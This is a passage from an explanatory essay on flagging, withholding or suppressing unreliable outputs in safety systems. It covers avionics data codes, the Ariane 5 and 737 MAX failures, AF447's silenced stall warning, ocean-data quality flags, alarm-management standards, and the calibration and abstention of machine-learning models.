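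| No computed data | The sender cannot calculate a reliable value, for a reason other than its own failure | Ignore the value and use another source if there is one |
| Failure warning | The sender has detected a failure that makes the value unreliable | Ignore the value, use another source and record the fault |
| Functional test | The word contains test data | Accept it on the ground and ignore it in flight |

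The program must read the label before the status, because the meaning of the status code depends on the type of data. In an ordinary binary number, the bits 11 mean normal operation. In a word made up of separate on/off indications, they mean a failure warning, and in a number stored digit by digit, they mean a minus sign. A program that mistook a word of on/off indications for a binary number could therefore read a failure warning as normal operation.

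These codes are much cruder than a probability, since two bits cannot express "30%". If a receiver ignores every word marked invalid, the result is the same as if the sender had withheld it, but the code still shows that a value is missing and why. On the A330, a pilot's display shows a warning when a value is invalid, and the pilot can switch the display to another sensor unit. Depending on how severe a fault is, a unit on the A330 may flag its data, withhold them or shut down.

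A "normal operation" flag means only that the sending unit's own checks detected no fault. The ATSB reported that in the 2008 A330 accident, one unit sent erroneous data without detecting the error. Because a component's own flag cannot warn of faults that its checks miss, the A330's flight computers also compare values from three units.

### A rocket sensor that stopped sending data

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight, after both its inertial reference units shut themselves down. These units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdown to a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The number came from a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, but the specification required a unit to halt its processor after any software error of this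 kind.

This fail-stop design was meant to let a backup take over. But the backup ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the on-board computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

The Inquiry Board found that the designers had planned only for random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. It suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. One of *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, as ESA lists them, is that no sensor should be allowed "to stop sending best-effort data".

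Sending best estimates is sensible for a rocket in flight, which cannot be steered without orientation data. The units' hardware still worked in this case, so their best estimates would probably have been good. But a best estimate from a unit with a broken gyroscope could steer a rocket off course, so the data also need a reliable mark of their quality. The diagnostic pattern shows a related danger, which is that the receiver can mistake a status message for a measurement.

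### Quality flags in ocean and weather data

Scientists who collect ocean data have more reason than pilots to keep suspect readings, because an unusual reading may be a discovery. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS) runs a quality-control project called QARTOD, whose *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2017) gives the example of a sudden summer thunderstorm. Wind speeds may jump outside the expected range, and a program that automatically deletes those readings removes the record of the storm. The low ozone readings over Antarctica in the 1980s are a better-known case of real data that looked like errors.

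QARTOD attaches one of five flags to each reading. Flag 1 means the reading passed the critical tests, so a program can use it as preliminary data. Flag 2 means the reading is untested or its quality is unknown, and a program should not treat it as a pass. Flag 3 means "suspect or of high interest". A program that needs reliable values can leave these readings out of its calculations, but it should keep them and bring them to a person's attention.

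Flag 4 means the reading has failed a critical test. If a network operator distributes it at all, users must be able to see at once that its quality is unacceptable. Flag 9 marks a missing reading. In one of the manual's examples, the file contains −9999 wherever a salinity value is missing. A program that ignored the flag and averaged one missing value with nine readings of 30 would report a salinity of about −973.

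The double meaning of flag 3 is deliberate. *Quality Control*, a page from the Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI), uses the same five flags and describes the third as either "interesting/unusual or suspect". An automatic range test can show that a wind speed is unusual, but not whether the cause is a storm or a broken instrument. Someone has to look at other evidence, such as the air pressure or a nearby buoy.

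Some networks also record why they flagged a reading. In one scheme that IOOS describes, separate bits show that the salinity is out of range, that it has not changed for some time or that someone has disabled the sensor. A repair crew needs this detail, but a user who wants a quick answer can rely on a summary flag, which takes the worst result from all the tests. The summary is a garbling in Blackwell's sense, since anyone with the detailed results can work it out but nobody can recover the details from it. Offering the summary loses no information as long as the network also keeps the detailed results.

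A flag can also change after a program first reads it. One QARTOD test looks for spikes by comparing each reading with the ones before and after it, so the newest reading carries flag 2 until the next one arrives. IOOS therefore advises users, including automated ones, to recheck the flags on several earlier readings. A program that reads each flag only once could keep using a spike that the network has since marked as bad.

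Apart from such updates, IOOS wants the archive to keep the data and flags exactly as users received them, with later corrections in separate records. Investigators can then see what information people had when they made a decision, and engineers can check whether a test rejected good readings.

### When the receiver is a person

Unlike a program, an operator gets tired reading every flag. Blackwell's theorem doesn't account for the time it takes to read a signal. Axelsson's detector raised 10,098 alarms in a million cases. At ten seconds each, an operator would need 28 hours to read the alarms and about 116 days to read the estimate for every case. The operator could ignore most of the estimates, but would still have to find the ones that matter.

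People also make mistakes when they combine evidence. Amin and colleagues express the benefit of showing someone an AI system's output as

$$\text{benefit} = v(A \mid H) - \text{behavioural penalty}$$

Here $v(A \mid H)$ is the most that the AI's information $A$ could reduce the person's expected loss, given the information $H$ they already have. The penalty is the loss from using the output badly. An ideal user incurs no penalty, so the benefit cannot be negative, as Blackwell's theorem implies. For anyone else, showing the output does harm whenever the penalty is larger than $v(A \mid H)$.

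Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly share a source. Suppose the component's 30% estimate already accounts for the operator's second reading. The correct probability is then 30%, but an operator who counts the reading again will arrive at 68% and act on an event that is probably not happening. The reading alone would have given 32% with the base rate in the earlier table, so this operator would have decided better without the component's estimate.

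In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, the best policy depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, even people who ignore the overlap benefit from seeing the AI's output. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse, and its output is worth showing only if the AI is good enough to outweigh the harm from counting the shared information twice. With a large overlap, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Amin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse under some conditions. Other researchers have tested full disclosure on fact-checkers and compared plain alarms with graded ones.

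Supporters of passing everything on reply that this objection justifies changing what the operator sees, but not discarding the output. The component can send every result, and a separate program can select which ones trigger an alarm, which appear on a screen without one, and which go only into a log. A display can also list the evidence behind an estimate, so that the operator is less likely to count the same evidence twice.

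The A330 already ranks its fault messages in this way, which spares the pilots' attention while keeping the information that maintenance staff need. A fault that needs immediate action turns on a flashing red light and usually a continuous sound. Less urgent faults produce an amber light and a single chime, or an amber message with no sound. Some faults that do not affect the flight appear to the crew only after landing. The most minor ones never appear to the crew, but maintenance staff can find them in the unit's memory.

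The ranking is still a threshold, however, and an output that goes only into a log cannot help an operator who has to decide now. In the worked example, the 30% estimate is useful only if the operator sees it together with the second reading. A display could hide such estimates by default and show them when other evidence supports them or when the operator asks. If it never shows them, the operator still misses the 15 events they could have caught, although engineers can later find those misses in the log and lower the cut-off.

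## The case for suppressing only by published rules that operators can see

The A330's designers decided in advance which fault messages the pilots would see only after landing. Supporters of the third position accept this kind of suppression. They want engineers to decide at the design stage which alarms a system may block, publish the rule so that others can test it, and show operators when it applies. They object to letting a component determine case by case, during operation, whether to drop an output. Such a component often uses only its own signal, whereas an engineer writing a rule can study years of records and consider how bad a miss would be.

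Operators need to see when an alarm is suppressed, because an alarm's silence is evidence that nothing is wrong only if the alarm is working. Unless the suppression is shown, they cannot tell whether a silent alarm is working or suppressed.

### A notice in the cockpit

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a rule of this kind for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322. The current text, set out in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011. It requires the more urgent alerts to reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. This makes these alerts hard to miss or ignore, even when they are false, so paragraph (d) adds two requirements.

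Designers must prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary". They must also give pilots a way to silence the attention-getting part of an alert, such as its sound, when a fault in the alerting function triggers it and it interferes with safe flying. Pilots must not be able to operate this control by accident or habit. When they use it, the cockpit must show "a clear and unmistakable annunciation" that the alert is suppressed.

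The requirement for a notice applies to the pilots' control, but no such requirement accompanies the duty to prevent unnecessary alerts. Designers often meet that duty by blocking alerts at certain times. Guidance from DOT (2013), the US Department of Transportation, lists the blocking of alerts during phases such as take-off as a point for evaluators to check. Pilots may know about such a block only from a manual. A rule can therefore be visible in a weak sense, if operators can read it, or in a strong sense, if they can see it working.

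Garmin's *Inhibiting FLTA Alerts* describes a terrain-warning system that displays "TER/OBST INHIB" when the crew switches off its alerts, so the crew can see that they are off. The crew also keeps some protection, because on some satellite-guided approaches the system can still show "LOW ALT" if the aircraft is at least 164 feet too low at the start of the final approach.

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, also applies the alerting rules to failure flags on a pilot's main display, so a flag that marks data as invalid must meet the same standards as other alerts, including those on false and nuisance alerts.

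### Shelving alarms in a control room

Refineries and chemical plants follow ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IEC standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, calls for a written "alarm philosophy" that covers responsibilities, how alarm limits are chosen and how alarms are silenced. Control software based on these standards distinguishes three ways to silence an alarm.

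| State | Who sets it | Typical reason | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved | An operator | An alarm keeps repeating during a known problem | A timer |
| Suppressed by design | Logic that engineers wrote | The alarm means nothing in the plant's current state | A change in that state |
| Out of service | Maintenance staff | Someone is repairing the sensor | Staff return it to service |

A timer helps keep operators from forgetting an alarm they have hidden. According to *Alarm shelving and suppression*, the manual for the control-room program WinCC OA, a shelved alarm disappears from the operator's view but stays active in the system, and reappears when the set period ends.

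The out-of-service state was added later to the widely used OPC standard for exchanging plant data. In *For IEC 62682 add OutOfService*, Hunkar noted that the standard had one state for alarms suppressed by a program and another for alarms shelved by an operator, but none for alarms turned off for maintenance. Without that third state, the next shift might not know whether to ask an engineer, an operator or a repair crew why an alarm was off.

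According to WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving API reference*, the software also logs every such action with the operator's name, the alarm, the reason and the time, and a dashboard counts the alarms that are currently shelved or suppressed. Suppression in WinCC OA is designed to stop an alarm from arising at all, so the log can show that a rule was in force but not which alarms it blocked. To count the real alarms a rule has blocked, engineers would have to run the alarm logic again on stored sensor data.

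When operators stop a pump, the flow in the pipe falls to zero and the low-flow alarm sounds, although nothing is wrong. A typical rule blocks that alarm while the pump is stopped. Similar rules help with alarm floods, in which one event sets off many alarms at once. In ISA's *Applying Alarm Management*, Alford (2019) acknowledges that floods may still occur in plants that follow the basic practices of ISA-18.2, and lists further techniques, such as highlighting the alarm that came first and recalculating alarm limits as the process runs.

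### Patient alarms and equipment alarms

The medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 offers an alternative to silence when a measurement fails. Johner Institute's *IEC 60601-1-8* explains that the standard separates physiological alarm conditions, which concern the patient, from technical ones, which concern the equipment. When an electrode falls off, a monitor that detects the fault can replace the asystole alarm with a technical alarm. The nurse still comes to the bed, but does not expect a cardiac arrest. If the patient's heart has also stopped, the nurse will probably find out, though perhaps later than with an asystole alarm.

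Staff silence alarms too, and most of an amendment by IEC (2006) covers alarm systems with a single setting that turns off every alarm or every alarm sound. The standard's annex, *A.1 General guidance*, notes that many operators respond to alarms by disabling the alarm system or setting a limit so extreme that the alarm is effectively off. An extreme limit is harder for a colleague to notice because the alarm system still appears to be on.

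BSI's *Medical electrical equipment general requirements for basic safety and essential performance* states that it does not specify the circumstances that initiate an alarm condition, so it does not control everything that can silence an alarm. If a manufacturer's software discards a weak sign of asystole before it counts as an alarm condition, the rules about turning off alarms do not apply. The annex does encourage manufacturers to test their algorithms on standard databases and report false alarms and misses in a common format. A hospital could then at least compare how often different monitors miss real emergencies.

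### An alert missing from most 737 MAX jets

The software for one alert on the Boeing 737 MAX did not match the alert's published description. Two vanes on the aircraft's nose measure the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The alert, called AOA DISAGREE, warns the pilots when the vanes give conflicting readings. Boeing meant it to be standard, but it worked only on jets with a separate display sold as an extra, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019).

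The alert did not work on 80% of MAX jets, according to *Lawmakers Rip Boeing and FAA for Roles in Flawed Max* (Levin and Beene, 2020). Indonesian investigators cited its absence as a factor in the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. Boeing had known about the fault since 2017. The company said an internal review had found no effect on safety and had judged the fault acceptable until the next planned update of the display software (ASDNews, 2019). Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, according to a congressional committee (Levin and Beene, 2020). An FAA official told Reuters that Boeing waited 13 months before informing the agency in November 2018 (Insurance Journal, 2019).

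The software had tied the alert to an optional display by mistake, which left most pilots without it. A pilot who saw no message could not tell whether the vanes agreed or the alert did not work. Publishing a rule is therefore not enough unless someone also checks that each aircraft follows it.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* describes a similar gap between what people at Boeing believed MCAS would do and what it did. MCAS was software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. In 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". It did not shut down in the Lion Air crash or in the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, which killed 157 people. A 2012 design memo included an indicator to show when MCAS failed to activate, but Boeing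 left the indicator out of the finished aircraft.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to limit changes to the cockpit. In 2013 the chief engineer of the MAX programme listed the alerting rule, 25.1322, among the concerns that might raise extra pilot training above 16 hours or require a higher level of training. A new alert can add to an airline's costs if pilots have to learn what it means.

### Silencing a false stall warning

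In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the FAA made the AOA DISAGREE alert mandatory and required new MCAS software. If the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and lights a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" warning. Two readings alone cannot show which vane is wrong, so MCAS uses neither.

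The FAA allowed MCAS to stop working after a single failure because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. A system needed for safe flight must keep working after a single failure. Whether operation is safe without the output is a useful test for withholding in general. The inertial units on Ariane 5 would have failed this test because the rocket could not steer without them.

A faulty vane can also set off the stick shaker, as it did in both crashes. This device loudly shakes the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) reports that Canada's regulator said the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and required a switch to turn the device off.

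The US Congress followed in December 2022 with a law that requires every MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing must pay for the upgrades, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

Boeing's enhanced system uses five software monitors to check whether each vane behaves as it should in a particular situation. For instance, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle at take-off and settle near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If a vane fails a check, the system blocks its data from reaching other programs or substitutes a default value. It tells the pilots by showing "AOA FAIL" and the side of the faulty vane on their displays. The switch is a backup for faults that the monitors miss.

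Boeing engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. The company doesn't say how many failures there were. If there were 30, catching all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't show how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane and deprive the aircraft of good data.

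The deadlines depend on when the FAA certified the largest model, the 737-10, which it did on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New MAX jets must therefore have both features from October 2027, but the law allows airlines to fly existing ones without either until October 2029. The FAA's plan, *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), commits it to evaluating the changes for the other MAX models and monitoring airlines' progress. Boeing has said that it will fit the system to all new MAX jets and offer a retrofit for the rest.

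### Suppression under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that prioritises emergency calls or helps to keep gas and water supplies safe. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 13, the provider must tell users how accurate the system is and what might reduce its accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, interpret its output and override or stop it.

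None of these articles mentions suppressed outputs. A regulator could reasonably argue that a filter that discards real alarms creates a risk, so the log should include its decisions and the instructions should include its error rate. But unlike the aircraft rule, the articles do not explicitly require a notice at the moment of suppression, and the power to override an output is of little use to someone who never sees it.

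Article 12 specifically requires systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, to log the input data that led to a match. If the system finds a possible match and then discards it as doubtful, the provider could argue that there was no match to log.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act leaves aircraft largely to EU aviation law.

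### Cases the rule did not foresee

A fixed rule can fail in a situation its designers did not expect. Suppose a rule blocks the low-flow alarm whenever a pump is stopped, and a faulty signal shows that the pump has stopped when it is still running against a blocked pipe. The rule then blocks a real alarm. Designers can also misjudge which readings are possible. In 2009, very low airspeed readings silenced the stall warning on Air France flight 447 while the aircraft was stalled. A component that could weigh all the evidence at the time might do better in such cases.

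A bad rule affects every machine that uses it, but its errors follow a pattern, so investigators can find the fault once and correct it everywhere. If a component suppresses output case by case, with no visible rule or record, investigators may never learn that it made a mistake. Designers can also limit the harm from an unforeseen case by blocking only the sound of an alarm and leaving its message on the screen.

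Publishing a rule is harder for a filter that has learned from examples than for one written by hand. A manual can include the rule "Block the low-flow alarm while the pump is stopped." A program trained on thousands of heart traces may depend on so many numbers that publishing them all would not help a nurse predict which alarms it will block.

A hospital could instead publish limits on what the filter may do. It might let the filter block alarms for ventricular tachycardia but never for asystole, and require the alarm to sound whenever the filter returns no result. It could also publish the filter's error rate for each type of alarm. Those figures would go out of date whenever the developer retrained the filter, and the hospital, like the MAX pilots, would then have a description that no longer matched the software.

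Visible suppression can also bring back the interruptions that a filter is meant to remove. Pilots rarely need to silence a faulty stall warning, so one more message is a small burden. But the winning real-time filter in the 2015 heart-alarm competition blocked almost two thirds of the test alarms. A nurse who checked every blocked alarm immediately would do as much work as without the filter. Reviewing a quiet list every half hour would take less attention, but would be far too slow for a patient whose heart had stopped.

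## Whether a system can tell that its own output is wrong

Even if a system notifies the operator that it has blocked an alarm, whether it was right to do so depends on its self-check, the test it uses to rate its own output. Flagging works fairly well even when the self-check is bad, because the operator still has the output. Withholding leaves the operator with nothing to judge, so it helps only if the self-check works on the cases that matter most.

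A check can work well on average and still reject most reports of real emergencies. Suppose a component gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A check rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 right ones, or 80% of errors and only 10% of correct results. Now suppose that ten of the right outputs report real emergencies, which look so unusual that the check rejects nine of them. Rejecting the same number of outputs at random would lose only about one of the ten.

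The common kinds of self-check have different weaknesses.

| Check | What it compares | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | The output with fixed limits | Passes a fault inside the limits, rejects a real event outside them |
| Voting | Similar sensors with each other | Passes a fault that affects most of them, rejects the sensor that still works |
| Model confidence | The model's scores for each possible answer | Passes an unfamiliar input that happens to score high |
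| Unfamiliar-input test | The input with earlier data | Passes a fault that looks normal, rejects a rare real event |

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Aircraft computers calculate airspeed from that pressure, so a blocked probe makes the airspeed reading far too low. In BEA's example of an A330 in cruise, the reading drops from a correct 272 knots to 97.

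The flight computers had good checks for this fault. They normally use the middle value of three airspeeds, drop one that differs too much from the other two, and reject the remaining pair if they disagree. A separate check reacts if the airspeed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. It can detect ice blocking all three probes at once, which comparing the probes might miss. On flight 447 the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a mode without automatic stall protection, although the stall warning still worked.

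The pilot at the controls then raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. A wing stalls when its angle of attack is too large, and the stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle exceeds a threshold. But the vanes that measure this angle need enough airflow to align them, so the software treats all the angles as invalid if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. BEA says this rule is meant especially to prevent spurious warnings. It makes sense for an aircraft taxiing slowly, when a vane may point in any direction.

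In the stall, the angle of attack became so large that the pitot probes no longer faced the oncoming air. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots, which made the angle readings invalid and stopped the warning, although the aircraft was still falling. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning returned. This could mislead a pilot into raising the nose again, since doing so could stop the warning.

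Under the rule, a very low airspeed reading counted as evidence that the aircraft was barely moving, but a deep stall produced the same reading. On almost every flight, airspeed is below 60 knots only on the ground, where the rule is right, so tests on ordinary flights would have made it look nearly perfect. A landing gear signal showing whether the wheels were carrying the aircraft's weight could have distinguished a deep stall from slow movement on the ground.

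It is hard to say how much the warning's silence contributed to the crash. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots mentioning it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew either thought the warnings were false or thought the aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack directly, so when the warning stopped, the pilots had no reading of the angle that had triggered it.

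### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

A popular story about the ozone hole also involves a range limit. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists had programmed their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range. They found the low readings over Antarctica only after the British scientist Joe Farman reported ozone loss measured from the ground. RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, calls a similar version "mostly true, but not quite".

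Bhartia and McPeters, two members of the NASA team, gave a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere. The software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where one unit equals a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick. The software could not reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged them. RealClimate gives the lower limit as 180 units.

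The flag therefore correctly marked the method as unreliable at such low values, but it could not show whether the ozone was really low. The popular story is partly true, since the software did leave the flagged values out of the normal analysis, but it did not erase them.

Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team processed the October 1983 readings only in June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. After ruling out a failing instrument, the team compared the satellite values with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station's ozone figures were about twice as high, which was normal for the season. They were wrong, presumably because of operator error, and scientists later retracted them.

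New data from the South Pole matched the satellite readings in October 1984. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract about the low values that December, five months before Farman and two colleagues published their paper. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the abstract is strong evidence that NASA noticed the low values before reading that paper.

NASA could recover the readings because it had kept them. The team extrapolated the standard profiles below 200 units and reprocessed the data. The resulting map was inexact, but later maps made with better profiles show much the same pattern. The flags were also useful as a group, because a random instrument fault would be unlikely to keep producing low values over one continent in one season. Counting flags by place and date can therefore reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single flag.

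The usual advice to check a doubtful reading against an independent source can fail when that source is wrong. The ground station was independent of the satellite, but its readings were wrong, and the conflict between the two delayed the discovery by several months. Nobody could resolve it until more measurements arrived.

### Two frozen sensors against one that worked

Voting among sensors is meant to handle one bad sensor, but two can fail in the same way. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed off the French coast near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them and froze in flight, leaving both stuck at about 4 degrees. The pilot James Albright reproduces many of the investigators' findings in a case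 study.

This was a normal angle for cruising, so a range limit would not have flagged it. The two sensors also agreed, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning. The crew then tested the aircraft's automatic stall protection by slowing down at a much lower altitude than Airbus's manual specified. The protection did not activate because the computers were relying on the two frozen sensors.

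According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the sensor that still worked set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But the horizontal stabiliser at the tail had gradually moved to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed, and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

The two frozen sensors outvoted the working one in the protection system, but not in the warning system. A warning that needs only one valid sensor to exceed the threshold will produce more false alarms than a majority vote, but it still works when two sensors are stuck at a low value. A designer can reasonably use a majority vote to move the aircraft's controls and a more sensitive rule to warn its pilots.

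An incident in 2014 shows the voting in more detail. Germany's air accident investigator describes it in BFU's *Interim Report* (2015). The computers on an Airbus A321 calculated the mean of three angle-of-attack values and rejected any value that was too far from it. Suppose two frozen sensors both read $a$ and the working sensor reads $x$. The mean and the distances from it are

$$m=\frac{2a+x}{3}, \qquad |x-m|=\frac{2}{3}|x-a|, \qquad |a-m|=\frac{1}{3}|x-a|$$

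The working sensor is always twice as far from the mean as the two frozen ones, so it is the first to cross the limit. If the frozen sensors read 4.4 degrees and the working sensor correctly reads 1.4, the mean is 3.4, which is 2 degrees from the correct value and 1 degree from each wrong one.

Two of the A321's sensors froze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees during the climb from Bilbao with 109 people on board. As the aircraft flew faster, the angle at which the stall protection activates fell below the frozen readings. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute until the captain pulled the control stick fully back. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the working sensor, which the fault message also named.

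Technicians on the ground suggested turning off the unit connected to the sensor in the message, but doing so changed nothing. They then examined the three angle readings, which the aircraft had sent them automatically, and suggested that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew turned off one of the units with a frozen sensor, the protection switched off and the controls returned to normal. The aircraft landed safely. The message had flagged the wrong sensor, and the technicians could correct the error only because they also had the raw values.

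### Why the error and the failed check often share a cause

Voting among sensors is reliable when their faults are independent. Suppose each of three sensors freezes on one flight in 10,000. If the faults are independent, two sensors will freeze on the same flight about three times in 100 million flights. But if one freeze in 100 has a cause that also affects a second sensor, such as careless washing, double failures will be a hundred times as common, at about three in a million flights. Adding more sensors of the same design may not help much. EASA (2012) ordered a new emergency procedure for the A320 family after all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 became blocked during a climb. The regulator suspected the sensors' mounting plates.

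A single faulty unit can both produce wrong data and mark it as valid, as one did in the 2008 A330 accident. ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure* reports three occurrences of that fault, all on A330s. A unit that cannot calculate the angle of attack correctly may also be unable to calculate whether its result is valid.

The output and the check can also depend on the same input. On the A330, airspeed readings determine whether the angle of attack is treated as valid, and the Mach number (speed relative to that of sound) sets the stall-warning threshold. The threshold is higher at low Mach numbers, so blocked pitot probes that make the measured speed too low could delay the warning as well as silence it. Airbus reduced this risk by using the highest valid Mach number, but that helps only if at least one probe still works.

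The ozone software relied on standard profiles from measurements made before the hole had formed. These profiles limited both the values it could calculate and the values it accepted as normal, so the check had the same weakness as the calculation. Machine-learning models have this problem more generally, because they learn both their answers and their confidence from the same training data. If the data contain no examples of a certain heart rhythm, the model has had no chance to learn to recognize it or to report low confidence when it appears.

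### What model confidence can and cannot show

A simple classifier shows how confidence can rise on inputs that the model has never seen. Suppose it measures one feature of a signal, $x$, and calculates the probability of an event as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

Suppose a classifier that chooses between two answers was trained only on examples with values of $x$ between −2 and 2. The probability it gives for one answer is 50% at $x=0$, 88% at $x=1$ and 98% at $x=2$. If electrical interference then produces a value of 10, the classifier gives that answer a probability above 99.999999%. The probability is based on how far the input is from the boundary between the two answers, and an input can be far from that boundary because it is unlike anything in the training data.

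Calibration corrects a different problem. In 2025 Casacuberta and Kanade defined a model as calibrated to within $\epsilon$ if the average gap between its stated probability $h(x)$ and the actual frequency of the event is no more than $\epsilon$:

$$E\big[\,|E[y\mid h(x)]-h(x)|\,\big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A model can meet this standard and still be useless for checking its own output. If 1% of patients have a condition, a model that gives every patient a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot identify which cases are doubtful. Casacuberta and Kanade point out that calibration implies nothing about accuracy.

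Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model marks some of its answers "90% sure". Of these, 80% concern adults, for whom the model is right 95% of the time, and 20% concern children, for whom it is right 70% of the time, so overall it is right 90% of the time. If its accuracy for each group stays the same, it will be right only 82.5% of the time at a hospital where half of its "90% sure" answers concern children, and only 70% of the time at a children's hospital.

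A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be right within each of many groups. A model that met it for adults and children would stay calibrated when their proportions changed. It could still lose calibration after a change that its developers had not represented by a group, such as a new type of sensor. Multicalibration also takes a lot of computation to achieve. In the bounds that Casacuberta and Kanade cite, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of training steps by up to 64. Their method for fair abstention therefore uses a weaker standard, for which halving the error multiplies the steps by about four.

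Casacuberta and Kanade prove a bound that indicates how accurate the probabilities have to be. If a multicalibrated model replaces the true probabilities in Chow's rule, the extra expected loss is at most $4\epsilon\beta+\epsilon B$, compared with the best rule in a chosen class. Here $\epsilon$ is the calibration error, $\beta$ is the largest possible loss and $B$ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. In the earlier example, a miss has a loss of 100 and a human check has a loss of 0.5, so $\beta$ and $B$ are both 100. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the extra loss could be as high as 5 per case, ten times the loss from having a person check everything. The real loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee is useful here only when the calibration error is below about 0.1%. The acceptable error depends on the application, and one that hardly matters in sorting photographs could be unacceptable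 in a cardiac arrest alarm.

Abstention can also help one group and harm another. Suppose a model abstains on the 20% of cases in each group where its confidence is lowest. Most of its errors on adults are in those cases, but it makes most of its errors on children with high confidence.

| | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model answers every case | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
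| Cases answered after abstaining | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Errors on those cases | 10 (1.4%) | 26 (32.5%) | 36 (4.5%) |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to 4.5%, but the rate for children rises because the model abstains on children's cases that it was more likely than usual to get right. Equal abstention rates do not reveal this, so a hospital would need the error rate for each group. Casacuberta and Kanade's method also aims for accurate answers within every group. They tested it only on synthetic data, so their experiments confirm that it can work as designed but are weak evidence of how well it would protect real patients.

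### Detecting inputs unlike the earlier data

Since confidence can be high on an unfamiliar input, many systems test the input separately. COMPOSER, the sepsis model, does this by comparing a patient with stored examples. Another method is to predict what a sensor should read and measure the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the residual.

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) uses residuals to find falsified data in eight signals from Purdue University's research reactor. The data came from simulated replay attacks, in which an intruder replaces live readings with a recording of earlier, genuine ones. A range limit is almost useless against this, because every replayed value was once a real reading. The paper also cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that a common statistical fault detector's alarm rate during a replay attack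 can approach its rate when there is no attack.

The Purdue program works in four steps.

1. A neural network trained only on normal operation predicts the next value of each signal from recent values of all of them.
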